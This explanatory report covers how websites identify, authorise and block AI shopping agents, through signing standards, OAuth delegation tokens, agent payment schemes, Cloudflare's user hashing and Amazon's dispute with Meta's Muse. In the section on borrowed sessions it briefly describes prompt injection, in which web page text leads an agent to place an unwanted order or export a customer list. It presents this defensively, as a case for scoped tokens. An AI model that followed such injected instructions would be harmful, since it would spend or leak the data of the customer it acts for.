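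Perplexity could also keep a single key on its servers and have Comet request a signature whenever the Assistant acts. Comet already sends screenshots to those servers and receives instructions, so the extra delay might be tolerable. The servers would still need a way to tell a genuine copy of Comet from an imitation, and a thief could copy whatever token the browser used for that. But Perplexity could immediately cut off one misbehaving installation, which it could not do with a key built into every copy. This looks like the most workable of the three designs, though Perplexity would see the address of each request it signed, or at least the site's domain.

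An open-source agent on someone's own computer may have no company running it. Its user could publish a key on a personal domain, but the signature would identify the user rather than a company.

If operators solved the key problem, a browser running a local agent could sign only the requests that result from the agent's actions. The shop could then tell which clicks came from Comet's Assistant and which came from the customer, even within one session. But it would still be relying on the browser to sign every automated click.

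The standards work offers little guidance on agents that run locally, such as in the user's own browser. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The charter on its *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page includes AI agents that act for end users, but doesn't separate local agents from hosted ones. An earlier IETF proposal, *Web Bot Auth*, had left out most such agents as too uncertain and complex. Meunier and Major define an agent broadly enough to include one in the user's own browser, but they give no guidance on storing keys there.

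Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a category called "signed agents" for software that end users direct, and used agents in remote browsers as its example. In *Know Your Agent*, the consultant Tom Loosemore (2026) advises companies and public services to check signatures where they exist, but also to put limits on important actions, such as spending caps and a fresh confirmation from the user. These limits protect a service even when an agent sends no signature.

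### Who signs so far

Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, posted the first drafts of Web Bot Auth to a mailing list in April 2025. In these drafts, crawlers sign their web requests using a standard published in 2024. The IETF approved a charter for a working group on 23 October 2025, and the group adopted the protocol as its own draft on 1 September 2026. Adoption means the group has agreed to work from this text, which can still change. The work is well behind the charter's schedule, which set April 2026 as the date for sending a finished specification to the IETF's leadership for approval.

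Companies are already signing and checking agents' requests before the final version is out. OpenAI has signed its agent's requests since at least August 2025, and Google signs some of Google-Agent's requests. Plushcap's *The age of agents cryptographically recognizing agent traffic* lists the first partners in Cloudflare's signed-agent category as ChatGPT agent, the payments company Block's agent Goose, and two companies that rent out browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. A guide called *web-bot-auth* lists Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud division AWS and the hosting company Vercel as companies that check signatures.

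Meta seems to have joined them in October 2026. Jérôme Segura of DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, reported on 30 October that Meta had been signing some requests from Muse and from its crawler Meta-WebIndexer since around 12 October. He said the number was growing but still relatively small, and gave no count. Meta had not announced the change. Segura inferred from the traffic that it was a test, and thought the first signed requests might have used a different name, Meta-ExternalTest.

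This is one company's observation of the traffic it handles, but a valid signature is hard to mistake for anything else, so Meta probably does sign some requests. For shops, it matters more that the share of signed requests is small. Segura concluded that sites still need fingerprinting to find most of Muse's visits. DataDome sells fingerprinting, but the conclusion follows from the numbers Segura described, because a shop that looked only for signatures would miss most of Muse's traffic.

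If Meta eventually signs everything, shops will be able to tell Muse from impostors, but they will also be able to block it more easily and without blocking other visitors by mistake. An operator therefore has good reason to sign only if it expects sites to welcome its agent. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* argues that operators with nothing to hide should meet less friction if they identify themselves. That holds for sites that object to bad behaviour, but a shop may object to a well-behaved agent because it belongs to a competitor.

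### Who decides which agents to trust

Once a shop has verified that a request comes from agent.example, it still has to decide whether to trust agent.example. Few shops have time to investigate hundreds of operators, so many will probably use a list that someone else maintains. Critics fear that the companies behind these lists will decide which agents can use the web.

Cloudflare is the obvious candidate. It employs one of the draft's two authors, filters traffic for many websites and runs BotBase, a directory of bots and agents. Operators apply for verification through its dashboard. Cloudflare says that rejected operators must ask its support team for the reason, and that it removes services that break its rules from a global allowlist. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* describes the programme as "centralized and curated". It says that applicants must reach a minimum volume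 of traffic, and that Cloudflare drops them from the list if they become inactive. A new operator could struggle to reach that minimum, since it may need to be verified before it can attract the users who would generate the traffic.

The same worry disrupted the working group's meeting in Montréal in November 2025, where several engineers challenged the plan so strongly that the chairs skipped the detailed proposals and went back to discussing what problem the group should solve. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), Daniel Gillmor argued that if sites and hidden bots kept trying to outwit each other anyway, signing would mainly give well-resourced companies easier access. Alissa Cooper expected commercial operators to manage and was more concerned about independent ones with little money. Gillmor also gave the example of Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, which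 might want to see the prices a shop shows to anonymous visitors. If its software had to identify itself, the shop could show it different prices or block it.

Defenders of signing reply that the protocol needs no gatekeeper. Any operator with a domain can publish a key, and any site can check it without prior contact. Anyone can also publish a list of trusted agents. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a common format in which a registry is a list of web addresses, each leading to an agent's description of itself. An ordinary file server or a public code repository could host one. The description can include contact details, the expected number of requests and whether a user triggers them.

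Signing could even help small operators. Nottingham notes that sites now judge bots largely by network address, which favours companies that control their own addresses. A small operator on a shared cloud server can be blocked because of something another customer did. With a signature, it could build its own reputation and keep it when it changes provider.

The reply answers the criticism of the protocol better than the criticism of Cloudflare. An open format lets anyone publish a list, but it doesn't make shops use more than one. If most shops accept the default settings of the company that filters their traffic, that company's list will matter far more than the others. Browserbase, which signs its customers' traffic, compares the signature to a passport, whose usefulness depends on how many parties accept it. Under the approved charter, the working group should avoid "architectural bottlenecks"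 and address effects on the openness of the web, but it has little control over which lists shops use.

An alternative design would keep sites from singling out individual agents. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes that an organisation called an anchor vet each bot and issue it a credential. The bot then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else, to show a site that it holds a credential from that anchor. The site learns which anchor vetted the bot but not which bot it is, and can still limit how many requests each bot makes. The working group scheduled 40 minutes each for this proposal and the signing draft at its July 2026 meeting.

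Because the credential is anonymous, a site cannot use it to keep a list of allowed or blocked bots or to audit what a particular bot did, and some abuse, such as trying stolen passwords on many accounts, becomes harder to trace. The anchors would also be gatekeepers of a kind, and Rescorla and Barnes think the system would work most simply with only a few of them. They suggest that a large company that delivers traffic for many sites could run its own. But an anchor would have less control over what happens after it has vetted an agent. Amazon could not use the credential to refuse Muse while admitting other agents from the same anchor, though it might still recognise Muse by its network addresses or behaviour.

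## How can an agent show whom it acts for and what it may do?

A shop can give an agent its own token, a piece of data that records which customer the agent acts for, what it may do and when the permission ends. An agent working in the customer's logged-in session has no such record. It can do almost everything the customer can, and the shop cannot tell what the customer agreed to. Standards groups, payment companies and researchers have proposed several forms of delegation, in which a user grants an agent limited authority that others can check, but most of them need the shop to take part.

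### What a borrowed session allows

Suppose a customer tells an agent to spend up to $50 at shop.example by the end of Sunday. The agent works in the customer's session, so the shop's server accepts any request from the agent that it would accept from the customer. The agent could therefore order a $900 coffee machine with the stored card, read every past order, or buy a gift card and email it to a stranger. The $50 limit exists only in the customer's instruction and any controls the operator has built. The shop has no record of the Sunday deadline either, and the session may stay open for weeks.

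An agent that works properly will keep to the instruction. The risk comes from mistakes and from prompt injection, in which text on a web page tricks the agent into following someone else's instructions. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) describes an office agent that uses an employee's access to a customer database. If injected text makes the agent export the customer list at 2 a.m., the security log shows an authorised employee running an authorised export, and it has no field for the software. Similarly, the shop's records would show only that the customer had bought a coffee machine.

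### How a limited token works

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving one company's software limited access to an account at another company. People use it when they let a scheduling app read their calendar. For the $50 errand, the steps might be:

1. The operator registers its agent with the shop.
2. The agent sends the customer to a page on shop.example, where the customer logs in. The agent does not see the password.
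3. The page lists what the agent has asked to do, and the customer approves it.
4. The shop issues a signed token to the agent.
5. The agent attaches the token to its requests instead of a session cookie, and the shop checks the token before it acts on each one.

The contents of the token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://shop.example",
  "aud": "https://api.shop.example",
  "sub": "customer-4821",
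  "act": { "sub": "https://agent.example" },
  "exp": 1796601600,
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "purchase", "currency": "USD", "max_total": "50.00" }
  ]
}
```

- `iss` is the issuer of the token, and `aud` is the service that should accept it.
- `sub` is the customer, and `act` is the agent acting for them. This pairing comes from RFC 8693, an extension to OAuth published in January 2020.
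- `exp` is the expiry time, here midnight UTC at the end of Sunday 6 December 2026.
- `authorization_details` contains the permission itself. It comes from a 2023 extension, although the field names inside it are made up for this example. Ordinary OAuth permissions are short labels such as `orders.write`, which would let the agent order anything at any price.

If a web page now tricks the agent into ordering the coffee machine, the shop refuses because the price is over the limit. It also refuses requests for past orders because the token does not cover them. The agent could still waste up to $50. The customer can cancel the token without logging out of the account, and the shop can record that the agent placed the order.

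A Darinor blog post notes that the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, recommended in October 2025 that agents stop impersonating users and act under delegated authority instead. The post also says that most agent software still impersonates its users, but this is one blogger's impression rather than a count.

The spending limit is harder to enforce than the expiry date. The token doesn't change when the agent buys something, so the shop has to keep a running total and decide whether delivery and tax count. After the agent buys a $32 kettle, $18 of the $50 is left. If the customer had meant the $50 to cover three shops, none of them could enforce it, because each sees only its own orders. Three separate $50 tokens would allow $150. A bank or a digital wallet could enforce a limit across shops because all the payments pass through it.

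Agents may also pass work to other agents. RFC 8693 allows a token to list the earlier agents in the chain, but for information only, so a service decides whether to allow a request based on the latest agent. A shop could see that a travel agent's software had passed work to a shopping agent, but the standard provides no way to check that each step stayed within the customer's original permission.

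Loosemore says a service should make three checks before any important action. It should check the operator's signature, then whether the token permits this exact action and is still valid, and finally whether the action is within the service's own limits. The service then sends a receipt to the person, who can challenge what the agent did. The service must make these checks itself because a hijacked agent won't stay within its permission.

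### Permissions that many sites could check

The token in the example is valid at only one shop, and the operator has to register with every other shop separately. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general design with three linked tokens. It builds on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, which lets people sign in to one site with an account from another. The first token identifies the user, the second describes the agent, and the third records that the user has authorised the agent, and within what limits. A shop could check the third token without having issued it, if it trusted the company that vouched for the user.

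The shop would also have to interpret the limits in the same way as the user. This is easy for "up to $50 by Sunday" and much harder for "something nice for my sister, but nothing extravagant". South and colleagues suggest translating such instructions into structured rules that people can inspect. The shop can enforce these rules, but the translation can go wrong. A rule that allows any homeware under $50 would also allow cleaning tools that the user wouldn't want to give as a present, and the shop would approve the order even if it checked the permission correctly.

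Standards bodies are still at an early stage in working out how agents can prove whom they act for and what they may do. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), a post by an identity consultant, describes the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, where agent identity came up in the OAuth working group, in a group on identity for software that spans several systems, and in an exploratory session on tracing delegation. Flanagan found little of the discussion new, because standards groups have worked on authentication, delegation and privacy for decades. Flanagan also asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what identifying them means for the people they act for. These questions affect the design, because a token that proves a customer's permission also tells the site who the customer is. The site already knows this in a logged-in account,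 but on a page that needs no account, the token would take away the reader's anonymity.

### Cloudflare's Trusted Agent Delegation

Cloudflare bases its position paper of 5 November 2026 on what it calls the Intermediation Principle. Under this rule, as quoted by Rijo, the business relationship between site and user and each side's security responsibilities "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". A site should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a user who comes through an agent, just as it could if the user had come directly.

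In the kettle example, this means the shop still owes the customer a refund if the kettle arrives broken, even though software ordered it. A customer banned for fraudulent returns should not be able to use an agent to shop there again unnoticed. Cloudflare wants the agent and its operator to be accountable as well, because an agent can do things no person could, such as work around the clock and on many tasks at once.

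The principle is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether a shop has to admit the agent. Amazon could fully accept it and still block Muse, since Muse's users can visit the store themselves. In the same week, Cloudflare gave its customers controls to see which agents visit and to block some of them only on pages with advertisements (*See the agents, set the terms*, Cloudflare, 2026).

The paper also sets out a four-level scale of user identity and announces a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation, which plans to take the work to standards bodies, including the IETF. Cloudflare did not name the members, so it is hard to judge whether the coalition is supported by operators, whose agents would have to supply the information. The main proposals cover hosted agents such as Muse. Rijo reports that the paper deals separately with agents in the user's own browser, so it is less useful to a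 shop having trouble with Comet.

The coalition wants to solve a problem that Cloudflare's documentation calls transitive trust. A site may trust an agent's operator without trusting every user behind it. Millions of people could use the same agent, and if one of them abuses a shop, the shop would prefer not to block the rest. Cloudflare is experimenting with a header that passes on information about the end user. Until such a header is in general use, Cloudflare offers sites the Hashed User ID.

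### What a Hashed User ID links

Cloudflare's servers, not the agent, generate the Hashed User ID, as Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) explains. The ID therefore works without the operator's cooperation or knowledge, but only if the site is a Cloudflare customer and has switched the feature on.

When anyone logs in to such a site, the request passes through Cloudflare before reaching the site's server. Cloudflare hashes the username from the login form into an identifier that looks random. The same username on the same site always gives the same identifier. Lee writes in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that Cloudflare does not log or store the username itself as part of this service.

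Cloudflare makes each identifier specific to one site. If a customer uses the same email address at a kettle shop and a pharmacy, the two sites see unrelated identifiers, so they can't find shared customers by comparing identifiers. A hash of the username alone would let them do so, because it would be the same at every site. Cloudflare itself could still link the two accounts, because its servers handle the login requests for both.

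Within one site, the identifier links a lot of information about a user. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* lists what a site can review for each user, including network addresses, locations, devices, browsers and recent logins. The site can then write a rule that blocks or challenges only that user. This is useful when many customers' agents share the same cloud addresses, since blocking an address would shut them all out. It also works against someone who keeps changing addresses. Lee argues that attackers can change addresses easily, but that creating a believable new account each time takes much more effort.

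The shop could already link most of these visits, because it has the username in its own records. Now the tool that filters its traffic can link them too, and can show months of a customer's logins with their locations and devices. Visits by the customer and by the customer's agent appear under the same identifier. If a customer logs in at home in Leeds and the agent logs in ten minutes later from a data centre in Virginia, the shop sees one account in two places. It might conclude that the customer uses an agent, or that someone has stolen the password.

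The Hashed User ID helps a site act against one account, but it doesn't show who is using the account or what the customer has allowed them to do. It depends only on the username, so a thief who logs in with the customer's password gets the same identifier as an agent with permission to spend $50 or an agent with no permission.

Anonymous credentials are meant to give sites some of the same control with less tracking. Cloudflare, which is contributing to work on them at the IETF, describes them as a way to limit how many requests a user makes, or to block a malicious user, without identifying anyone or linking their visits. Neither these credentials nor the anonymous design for bots that Rescorla and Barnes propose would hide much inside a logged-in account, because the site has to know whose account it is. Both would help more on pages that people can read without logging in.

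### Consent at the payment stage

If the agent buys something, the card network and the customer's bank also handle the transaction, and they may be able to check the customer's consent even if the shop cannot. Card networks and technology companies introduced four schemes for this in 2025.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signed web request as Web Bot Auth. The agent marks the request as browsing or paying, and can add signed details that help the shop recognise the customer. The shop checks the signature against the keys of agents that Visa has approved. Because the agent signs the request, the shop has to trust the agent, and Visa's vetting of it, that the customer wanted the purchase.

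Mastercard Agent Pay works mainly inside the card network. It replaces the card number with a token tied to a registered agent and to the permission the cardholder gave. Mastercard and the cardholder's bank check the token when the payment reaches them. Mastercard announced the scheme in April 2025 and planned to open it to all US cardholders by the end of that year.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, relies on the customer's signature. If the customer is present, the shop signs the basket with its final price and the customer approves it with a key on their device. If the customer is away, the agent carries an "intent mandate" that the customer signed beforehand, with limits on what it may buy. An intent mandate would suit the $50 errand well. Google published the specification in September 2025 with the backing of more than 60 companies.

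In the same month, OpenAI and Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which let people in the US buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. The customer approves the purchase in the chat. The seller then receives the order through an API, along with a Stripe payment token that is valid for one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time.

| Scheme | What carries the customer's consent | Who checks it | What the shop has to do |
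|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | A request signed by an approved agent | The shop, or the company that filters its traffic | Check signatures |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | A card token tied to the agent | Mastercard and the cardholder's bank | Accept Mastercard |
| Google AP2 | A mandate signed with the customer's key | The shop and the payment companies | Support the protocol and sign baskets |
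| OpenAI and Stripe | A payment token limited by shop, amount and time | Stripe | Build an API for orders |

AP2 gives the best evidence of consent, because the customer's own key signs the limits and the shop can keep the mandate in case of a dispute. It also needs the most new infrastructure, since the customer's device, the agent, the shop and the payment companies all have to support it. The OpenAI and Stripe scheme started with a large marketplace and a popular chatbot, but it covers only sellers that have opted in. Launch announcements don't reliably show how many purchases now go through any of these schemes.

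A related approach puts the limits in a wallet. In August 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced wallets meant to give agents a verifiable identity and a way to pay. According to ID Tech Wire's *Cloudflare introduces wallet handles for AI agent identity and payments* (2026), the owner keeps money in a main wallet and gives each agent a virtual one with an allowance, a list of permitted merchants and a maximum transaction size. The owner can review and override what the agent does. A customer could set a $50 allowance and permit only shop.example, but the Sunday deadline would need a separate setting or a reminder to close the wallet. At the time of the announcement, people could only reserve a wallet name, and payments were to follow in a later release.

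All of these schemes protect the customer's money better than they protect the customer's account. An agent that pays from a $50 wallet while working in the customer's session can't spend more than that from the wallet, but it can still read past orders, post a review, or pay with the card the shop has on file.

The number of schemes is itself a problem for shops. In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), PYMNTS expects no single protocol to win and warns merchants against waiting for one. A small shop that took this advice might have to support several protocols or leave the choice to its payment provider.

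### The Personal Agent Protocol

On 6 October 2026, a group of companies announced the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard that covers more than payment and defines how people's agents interact with businesses. Its developers are Sierra, Meta, Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). Sierra, which leads the work, sells AI customer-service agents to companies.

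Sierra's co-founder Bret Taylor wants the protocol to let businesses tell bots from people and see what agents do on their sites, according to BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents*, which summarises a CNBC report. Amazon has demanded something similar of Comet and Muse. Meta, one of the protocol's developers, launched Muse only a month earlier without such a standard.

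The gaps in the membership matter as much, because if the largest operators and shops stay out, an agent will still meet many sites where the protocol does not apply. OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined at the time of the announcement, even though Taylor also chairs OpenAI's board, and Amazon is not on the list either. Some companies are also backing more than one approach. Dina (2026) points out in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* that Stripe and Shopify were already on Visa's rival protocol, and Stripe also has its scheme with OpenAI. By late November, competing AI companies were reportedly working on common protocols out of concern that their agents would otherwise be unable to communicate (PYMNTS, *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation*, 2026).

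### What works if the shop does not cooperate

An operator can limit an agent's spending without any help from the shop. A card token such as Mastercard's works at any shop that accepts the card, because the network and the bank do the checking. A single-use card number works the same way, and Muse can already pay with one. The operator can also restrict the agent in its own software. These limits protect the customer, but the shop may learn nothing about the agent or what the customer approved.

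An agent can sign its requests to a shop or attach a permission without being asked, but neither has any effect until the shop checks it. An OAuth token can't exist unless the shop issues it. AP2's signed baskets, the OpenAI and Stripe protocol and the Personal Agent Protocol all need the business to build something. The Hashed User ID needs the shop and Cloudflare to take part, but not the operator.

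The shop therefore decides whether a customer can delegate limited access to an account. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes retailers differing on whether and how to let agents in. Some have good reason to build the access, because a purchase made by an agent is still a sale. Others may prefer customers to visit the site themselves and see advertisements and recommendations. If a shop offers no token, even an operator willing to use one has to keep its agent away or send it in with the customer's full session.

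## What do websites' terms require of agents, and how are they enforced?

Large websites generally forbid automated access without their permission, and only a few have written rules for agents that act for a customer. The terms are a contract between the site and the account holder, so they bind the account holder more clearly than the agent's operator. Sites mostly enforce them by blocking the agents they can recognise. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September 2026, and by mid-October an airline and two banks were also blocking agents.

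### Bans, permission and identification

Amazon's Conditions of Use, which every shopper accepts, include a licence to use the store that has long excluded "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools". This wording fits scrapers, which copy prices and listings in bulk, better than an agent that reads a page only to place one order the customer asked for. Amazon nevertheless applies its conditions to shopping agents and treats any agent it has not approved as unauthorised.

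Amazon's rules are clearer for the businesses that sell through its store. In March 2026 it amended its agreement with them to require that automated agents identify themselves at all times, follow a separate agent policy and stop when Amazon tells them to. A seller can therefore use an agent in a seller account if it meets these requirements.

eBay updated its User Agreement in February 2026 to mention AI shopping agents by name. It bars "buy-for-me" agents, bots driven by language models, and any process that places orders without human review, unless eBay has given express permission. The mention of human review suggests that eBay worries most about automatic purchases. But because the list also covers bots driven by language models in general, an agent that only filled the basket and left the last click to the customer would probably still need permission.

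Social networks restrict automation too. LinkedIn bars bots that add contacts, send messages or post. Facebook's terms bar people from collecting data by automated means without Meta's permission, which is much the same requirement that Amazon says Meta's Muse assistant failed to meet. In *Amazon Blocks Meta’s Muse AI Assistant* (2026), the technology writer John Gruber suspected that Meta also has technical protections to keep other companies' agents out of Facebook and Instagram.

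Of these rules, only Amazon's terms for sellers make identification a separate duty. The others require permission, which has a similar effect because an operator can hardly ask for permission without saying who it is. A site can still refuse even an agent that identifies itself properly.

A customer who sends Meta's agent Muse to Amazon has agreed to Amazon's conditions, but Meta may not have agreed to them for Muse. If it hasn't, the customer is the one who breaks the agreement when Muse violates the conditions, even though Meta decided how Muse presents itself to the store. Few customers would know whether their agent identifies itself, and those who did could not easily change it. Whether the user or the operator is liable for a breach is a separate legal question, and a site can block an agent without settling it.

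### How Amazon blocked Muse

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon asked Meta to leave its store out of the service and that Meta declined. MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) also reports the refusal.

On the evening of Sunday 20 September, 12 days after the launch, Amazon began to block Muse. Amazon had failed to persuade Meta, so it appealed to its customers, who were bound by the contract. When they sent the agent to the store, they saw a pop-up that read, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use", and stated that Amazon's customers had agreed to those conditions.

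Constantin collected Amazon's objections to Muse, which Amazon gave to several news outlets. Amazon complained that Meta had never told it Muse would use the store, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also accused Muse of scraping account data and bypassing the personalised parts of its pages, so that shoppers saw products that did not reflect their history.

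Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that applications that buy from other businesses for customers should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part. She compared Muse to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which sell airlines' tickets.

If Muse had sent its name with every request, it would have met the first of the two demands in Hendrickson's statement, but Amazon would still have wanted it to leave. Meta's later test of signed requests therefore addresses only part of the dispute.

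Amazon evidently found a way to recognise Muse without the agent identifying itself by name. Hosted agents are the easiest kind to detect, and Amazon would probably find it much harder to block a local agent without also blocking some customers.

Meta did not respond when Bloomberg, Business Insider and GeekWire asked about the block. It had already written in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the same point in a video, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026).

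Amazon complained that Muse stores customers' login details. Meta says it does store them, but where the AI model cannot see them. This helps against prompt injection, because a malicious page cannot make the model reveal a password it has never seen. It offers less protection against Meta itself or someone who breaks into the virtual machine. Meta planned to release a version later in 2026 whose data it could not read because only the user would hold the key. This implies that Meta could technically access the data in the version it launched.

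Some security specialists shared the concern. The consultant Tate Jarrow, quoted by ABC News, would not trust Meta with so much access to personal information. Patrick Wardle, who co-founded a non-profit organisation for Apple security, warned that malicious software on a user's device could exploit Muse's access, and advised people not to install Muse. Both criticisms apply whether or not Muse identifies itself to Amazon.

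TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported in September that Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. By mid-October, users had reported that OpenAI's dots, xAI's Grok and an agent from the company Instinct could not use Amazon's store either.

In the week Amazon blocked Muse, Meta announced a partnership with Shopify, which provides the software for many independent online shops. Muse would be able to buy from all Shopify stores, according to *Meta Muse partners with Shopify and gets blocked by Amazon* (Hutchinson, 2026). Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy also agreed to let Muse shop on their sites.

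### Deliberate blocks and accidental ones

A Verge article of 17 October 2026, which Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes at length, described how the blocking had spread. JPMorgan Chase and the brokerage Charles Schwab confirmed they were keeping agents out of customers' accounts for security reasons. Delta Air Lines was preventing agents from booking tickets for users, and the review site Yelp said it admitted only agents covered by its paid data licensing programme.

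The Verge's evidence about Cars.com and the railway company Amtrak was weaker. It came from users whose agents had stopped working on those sites. The companies may have decided to block agents without announcing it, as The Verge suggested. But an update to a site's anti-bot software could also have blocked the agents, or an agent's operator could have changed it in a way that made it look more suspicious.

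Both kinds of block are common enough that guides for users now explain them. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) lists security blocks, agents that sites mistake for scrapers, and blocks that companies impose manually. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (Neely, 2026) also notes that some agents trigger systems that sites built to stop scrapers and fraud. No one has published a count of the failures of each kind.

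What an agent's operator can do about a block depends on whether the site intended it. If a travel site's anti-bot software stops an agent by mistake, the operator can sign the agent's requests or ask the company that runs the software to recognise the agent. Neither step would help at Delta, which has decided that agents may not book. The user may not be able to tell whether a block is deliberate, because an accidental one often looks like an endless CAPTCHA or a page that fails to load. Amazon's pop-up, by contrast, explained why the order had failed.

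Stricter checks also affect people who do not use agents, and Neely warns that such checks could mean more tests asking visitors to prove they are human.

### Refusing, charging or admitting

Businesses had to decide how to treat agents that had a customer's authority but did not behave like the customer. *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways* (Manic, 2026) describes the difficulty as an agent doing things for its customer that the customer would not do. For example, a person looking for a flight might check a few dates, while an agent could check every date in a month and repeat the search every hour. In October, some businesses refused agents, some charged them, and some built a separate access route for them.

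The banks and Delta refused to allow agents, at least for the actions that mattered most to them. Banks have an obvious reason to be cautious, because a mistaken transfer can lose a customer far more money than a small unwanted purchase and may be hard to reverse. Delta's reasons are less clear from its ban alone. It still sells a seat when an agent books one, but it may want to show the customer its own upgrades and conditions before the sale.

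Yelp requires payment for access. Neely suggests that such refusals may be a negotiating position that the right fee would change, or an early sign that the web is splitting into sites that admit agents and sites that don't, but concludes that nobody knows yet. Negotiation seems plausible for Yelp, whose main asset is the reviews and listings on its pages. Publishers have a similar interest. CJR's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (October 2025) described AI browsers such as Atlas and Comet as a new problem for media companies that want to limit AI access to their work. Negotiation is less likely to explain the banks' refusals, since they gave security as their reason.

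Walmart launched a separate access route for agents, called Agent Gateway, in October. In late November, it announced that people could use Meta's Muse agent to search its Black Friday offers. AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse can find and compare products through the gateway but cannot see the customer's Walmart shopping history or other personal information. Muse therefore has less access than it would have in the customer's logged-in session, and Walmart knows which company's agent is using the gateway.

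The table compares these sites' positions. The rules for Amazon, eBay, LinkedIn and Facebook come from their terms, and the other entries come from what the companies said or did in autumn 2026.

| Site | Position on outside agents | What the site requires |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, for shoppers | Bans agents it has not authorised | Amazon's permission |
| Amazon, for sellers | Allows agents on conditions | Identification, and stopping on request |
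| eBay | Bans shopping agents by default | Express permission |
| LinkedIn | Bans bots that message, add contacts or post | A person to do these things |
| Facebook | Bans automated data collection by default | Meta's permission |
| Delta | Stops agents from booking | The customer to book directly |
| JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab | Block agents from accounts | The account holder to log in directly |
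| Yelp | Admits agents that pay | A data licence |
| Walmart | Admits agents such as Muse | Access through its gateway |
| Shopify | Has opened its stores to agents | Access through its network |

When a site blocks an agent, its servers reject the agent's requests whatever the user or operator has agreed to, so blocking is a more reliable remedy than the terms themselves. But it works only against agents the site can recognise. Sites can give operators less reason to hide their agents by offering benefits to agents that identify themselves, as Walmart has done.

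### What operators disclose and whether they accept a refusal

Operators differ in how much they tell sites. Google puts "Google-Agent" in its agent's user-agent string and OpenAI signs its agent's requests, while Comet presents itself as Chrome. Meta's launch announcement describes in detail what Muse's users can see and control, but not whether Muse identifies itself to the sites it visits.

Perplexity has defended the lack of disclosure on principle. Its November 2025 blog post *Bullying is Not Innovation* argued that an assistant acting on a user's instructions has the same permissions as the user, and that websites should not be able to tell the two apart. On this view, a site that has admitted a customer does not get to decide separately whether to admit the customer's software.

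An operator can identify its agent and still keep accessing a site that objects. Google identifies the tools that fetch pages at a user's request, but according to its documentation, they generally ignore robots.txt because a person asked for the page. Since the tools identify themselves, a site that wants to refuse them can block them by name at its server, but it must do so itself.

At first, Meta ran Muse without a name that Amazon could recognise, and it declined to remove Amazon's store when Amazon asked. According to Neely, Meta argues that a site that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer using it. This is a good commercial reason for a shop to admit Muse, but a weaker reason for Meta to override a shop's refusal, since the customer can still visit the shop without an agent.

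### Do the terms protect customers or the site's own business?

Critics of the blocks suspect that sites are protecting their income. Amazon earns tens of billions of dollars a year from advertising, including sponsored products in its search results. If Muse reads those results and returns one kettle, the customer never sees the sponsored ones. Amazon also has its own AI shopping assistant, Rufus, which competes with Muse. Bishop presents the block as part of a wider fight over who will control the shopping experience and the relationship with the customer.

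Agents' behavior on shopping sites fits this explanation. Southern (2026), in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*, reported that in one month of traffic observed by the security company HUMAN, most agent requests went to product and search pages, where shops advertise and recommend products, rather than to checkout. People also view many pages for every order they place, so this pattern may not be particular to agents, and the data cover only the sites that HUMAN can see. Still, the data suggest that agents are replacing a large part of the customer's browsing as well as the final purchase.

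Amazon's own Buy for Me feature, which it began testing in April 2025, also places orders on other brands' websites for customers in the Amazon app. In January 2026, some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Amazon let them opt out on request, which is consistent with what Hendrickson asked of Meta. But Amazon left these retailers out only after they objected, and its complaint about Muse began with Meta's failure to ask first.

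Amazon answers the suspicion by citing consent, customer data and quality of service. On consent, it argues that a business should be able to choose the intermediaries that sell its goods, as restaurants and airlines do. Gruber instead compares the agent to a human assistant whom a customer has asked to buy something at Amazon. The assistant would simply buy it, and Amazon could hardly stop them.

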